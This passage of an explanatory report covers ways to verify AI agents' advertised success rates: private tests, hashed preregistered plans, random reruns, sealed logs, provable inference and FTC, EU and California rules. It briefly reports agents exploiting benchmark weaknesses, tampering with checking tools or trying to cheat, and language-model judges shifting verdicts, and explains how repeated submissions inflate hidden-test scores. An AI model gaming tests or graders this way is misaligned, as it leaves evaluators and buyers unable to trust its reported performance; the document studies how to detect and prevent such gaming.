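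When published information is incomplete, customers can't always supply what's missing from their own records. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products show users a detailed record of each action. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only warn users when they reach a limit. For many business agents, the public documents don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual tasks.

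The survey stops at the end of 2025, so some companies may have published more since. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Missing information is most suspicious when every seller must know it.

### Private tests

A test's owner can keep the tasks secret and still produce a figure that others have reason to trust. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, keeps the hidden inputs and correct answers on a separate, offline computer. An agent can alter the checking tools in its own workspace, but the grader uses clean copies.

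The researchers also reviewed all 2,912 attempts by 14 models. They set eight scores to zero because the agents had exploited a weakness or broken a rule. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and the rankings didn't change. The researchers caution that finding no exploits in a log doesn't prove that there were none.

A secret test loses value if developers can submit to it repeatedly. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies an attack that needs no access to the questions. If a hidden test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers, about half the sets will score slightly above 50% by luck. A majority vote of those sets will score about 55% on the hidden test but only 50% on new questions. With 1,000 sets, the score on the hidden test would rise to about 65%.

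Real developers don't submit random answers, but keeping each change that raises the score has a similar effect. The owner of a private test can limit this effect by restricting the number of submissions, reporting scores less precisely or replacing the questions. The disclosure record should therefore include how many scores the developer had already received from the same test.

### Plans registered in advance

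A plan registered in advance shows which test the company meant to report. To keep the plan confidential until the results are out, the company can publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the document. If anyone later changes a word of the plan, its hash will no longer match the published one.

In *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for robots, the auditors froze the analysis code and recorded its hash before each main analysis. They allowed at most one version of the code per plan to use the test data. The appendix lists every version of the plan with its date and outcome, including failed and inconclusive tests. Another auditor, who hadn't seen the analysis code, recalculated every reported number with separately written programs.

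A complete list of the seller's registered plans matters as much as the hash of each plan. The office agent's seller could register ten plans, publish their hashes and later reveal only the plan that produced 95%. Outsiders would notice only if all ten hashes were in one public register under the seller's name.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar method for benchmark scores, with a blockchain as the public register. The people or models checking a score would commit to their verdicts before seeing certain information. In a pilot study, language models acting as judges changed some of their scores after seeing that information, which is a reason to keep graders blind to it. A blockchain makes old entries hard to alter, but it can't show that they were accurate.

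### Random reruns

Rerunning every reported test would be expensive, but rerunning a small random sample may be enough to discourage false reports. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent evaluator repeat 2% of submitted evaluations. Each organisation would have at least one evaluation rerun per cycle, and the remaining reruns would be weighted towards scores close to a safety limit. Every submission would include the original scores, the settings and the confidence intervals. If a rerun fell outside the reported interval, a governing body would settle the dispute and record the outcome.

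The two sampling rules can conflict. If 20 organisations submitted ten results each, 2% would be four reruns, which can't cover all 20. The rules are compatible only if organisations submit an average of at least 50 results per cycle. Even then, if an organisation inflated 5 of its 50 results, there would be only a 10% chance that its single rerun would be one of them. In the Gujarat experiment, by comparison, engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings.

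Chance would also trigger some false alarms. Even if the original score was reported accurately, an agent with the same 80% chance of success on every task would score outside its original 95% interval on about one rerun in six, because both scores vary. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework in practice.

An auditor can't rerun live tasks like the office agent's, but can still regrade a random sample if the seller kept the logs and the records that the agent changed.

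### Sealed logs and proof of the model

Logs give the most information about how an agent earned its score, but they are the hardest item to publish. A seller can instead publish a hash of the complete set on the last day of the trial. An auditor who opens the logs months later can recalculate the hash and detect any later edits or deletions. The hash can't be used to detect logs that the seller left out before computing it, so the auditor still needs a separate count of tasks, such as one based on the seller's invoices.

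A seal also doesn't show whether the grading was right. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a leaderboard that can certify an evaluation's inputs and outputs but doesn't verify the scoring. If the office agent's grader counted a wrong email as a success, the sealed log would still record it as one.

Hardware can restrict who reads the logs. In a report with Pattern Labs, Anthropic describes methods for processing encrypted data so that it is readable only on servers verified as trustworthy. Anthropic developed these methods to protect its models and its users' data. A seller might use similar servers to run an auditor's grading program on customers' emails and release only the totals. People would still need to read some of the emails to check the program's grading.

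Buyers also can't easily tell which model they are using. The office agent's seller could run the trial with an expensive model and later switch to a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve that could expose such a switch. The provider commits to a particular model, then produces a mathematical proof that each response came from it. The proof is a zkSNARK, which lets others verify the calculation without seeing the model's internal numbers.

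The overhead of these proofs is 70 to 95 times the normal computation, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If the figures are comparable, this is still a large improvement, since *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best earlier methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

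At $0.40 per task, a customer with 10,000 tasks a month pays for $4,000 of model use. If costs rose in line with the overhead, proving every response would add $280,000 to $380,000, while proving a random 1% would add $2,800 to $3,800. If the seller had used a cheaper model for a tenth of the tasks, that random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of those tasks. The customer would have to choose the sample after receiving the responses; otherwise, the seller could use the expensive model only for the tasks it would have to prove.

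FlashProve is a prototype, and it addresses only one item in the record. A proof that a particular model wrote "I have moved the meeting" doesn't show that the meeting was moved.

### Objections to publishing the record

Most of the record can be published without the tasks, which matters because leaked tests are a serious problem for benchmarks. The benchmark's owner can give each task a code and publish the results under those codes. *OWE-Bench* partly addresses leaks of public tasks by having its agents search a copy of the web saved before the tasks became public, and none of their searches for the benchmark found its material. Leaks matter less for live tests, since next month's customers will set different tasks.

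Customer privacy is a good reason to withhold the office agent's logs, but not the totals. Rollout cards can mark logs as complete, redacted or available only on request, with a list of what is missing and why. A reader then knows whether 20 logs are absent because of a confidentiality agreement or because nobody saved them. Even with names removed, a description of an unusual merger could identify a law firm's client, so some per-task results may have to be reported in broad categories.

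Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping their prompts secret, because a competitor could copy them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the prompt in place of its text. A hash would show whether a company used the same prompt in April and June, but not whether the prompt contained hints about the test. An auditor would need to read the prompt to rule that out. Companies have less reason to withhold the number of earlier trials, which may be embarrassing but is not really a trade secret.

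Keeping the record takes little work if the software does it automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions to two existing testing programs, each about 30 lines long, that save a structured record of every run. They estimate that each further record then costs roughly nothing.

Checking the logs costs more. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, used two language models to audit saved results from seven agents for about $650, or $0.23 per judgment. At that price, two models could each check all 500 of the office agent's tasks for $230 in total. People still have to decide what the models should look for. For *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversations with simulated users, reading logs and adding rules for new kinds of failure takes about one working day after each batch of tests. *UserSWE* marks a score as untrustworthy only if the problem changed the result, so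 an honest success can still count even if the agent also tried to cheat and failed.

These costs are modest for a company selling to large customers. Repeated runs cost more, so a small seller might reasonably publish the record without a pass^8 figure if it said it had never measured one.

### Rules on product claims

American consumer-protection law already applies to advertised success rates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that cites a test must have evidence at least as strong as the advertisement implies.

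The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text. According to the complaint, the company had built the model to classify academic writing but marketed the tool for much broader use. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

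Workado's tool isn't an agent, but the office agent's seller could make the same mistake by testing the agent only on calendar invitations and advertising the resulting figure for all office work. Readers could spot this from the "task source" entry in the record.

The FTC has also challenged products closer to agents. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and the order became final in early 2025. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which claimed the software it sold could replace human sales and customer-service staff. That case mainly concerns promises about customers' earnings and refunds, so it is less relevant to measuring an agent's success rate.

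The law requires a seller to have evidence for a claim, but not to publish it. Buyers may learn what the evidence was only if the FTC investigates, after they have paid for the product. The FTC can also act against misleading omissions, so a seller that accurately claims "380 of 400" might still face action if it left out 100 abandoned tasks that mattered to buyers, although the Workado case doesn't settle that question. Securities law protects investors in a similar way, as in the Presto case.

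The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. An agent that only moves meetings would not normally count as high-risk, but a version that ranked job candidates could. These duties take effect later than the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 15 doesn't require the seller to publish logs, exclusions or unsuccessful trials.

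### Rules on catastrophic risk

Most of the newer AI rules address whether an advanced model could cause very serious harm. Their testing requirements are more detailed, but meeting them wouldn't verify a claim that an office agent completes 95% of its tasks.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. Raza and colleagues explain that providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including model evaluation, adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models as carrying it. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt from the documentation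 and information duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

The EU AI Act doesn't require outside testers for these models, but companies that sign the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Their detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

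California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by stating that no outsider took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ordinary reliability failures, such as an agent often sending emails to the wrong people, would fall far below that threshold.

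SB 53's redaction rule would also work well for product claims. Developers can withhold trade secrets and certain security information, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. If the office agent's seller followed the same rule, readers would know which parts of the record were missing, and an auditor could examine them later.

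International commitments are weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. A signatory could therefore decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for a particular model without breaking its commitment.

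*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but did not release it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't compare a company's tests with the government's requirements.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law as of December 4, 2026. Each would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

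The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could matter for ordinary products as well as catastrophes. If the office agent sent one client's confidential file to another, for example, the first client might have a claim. The final wording would determine whether that claim was against the model's developer or the company that built the agent.
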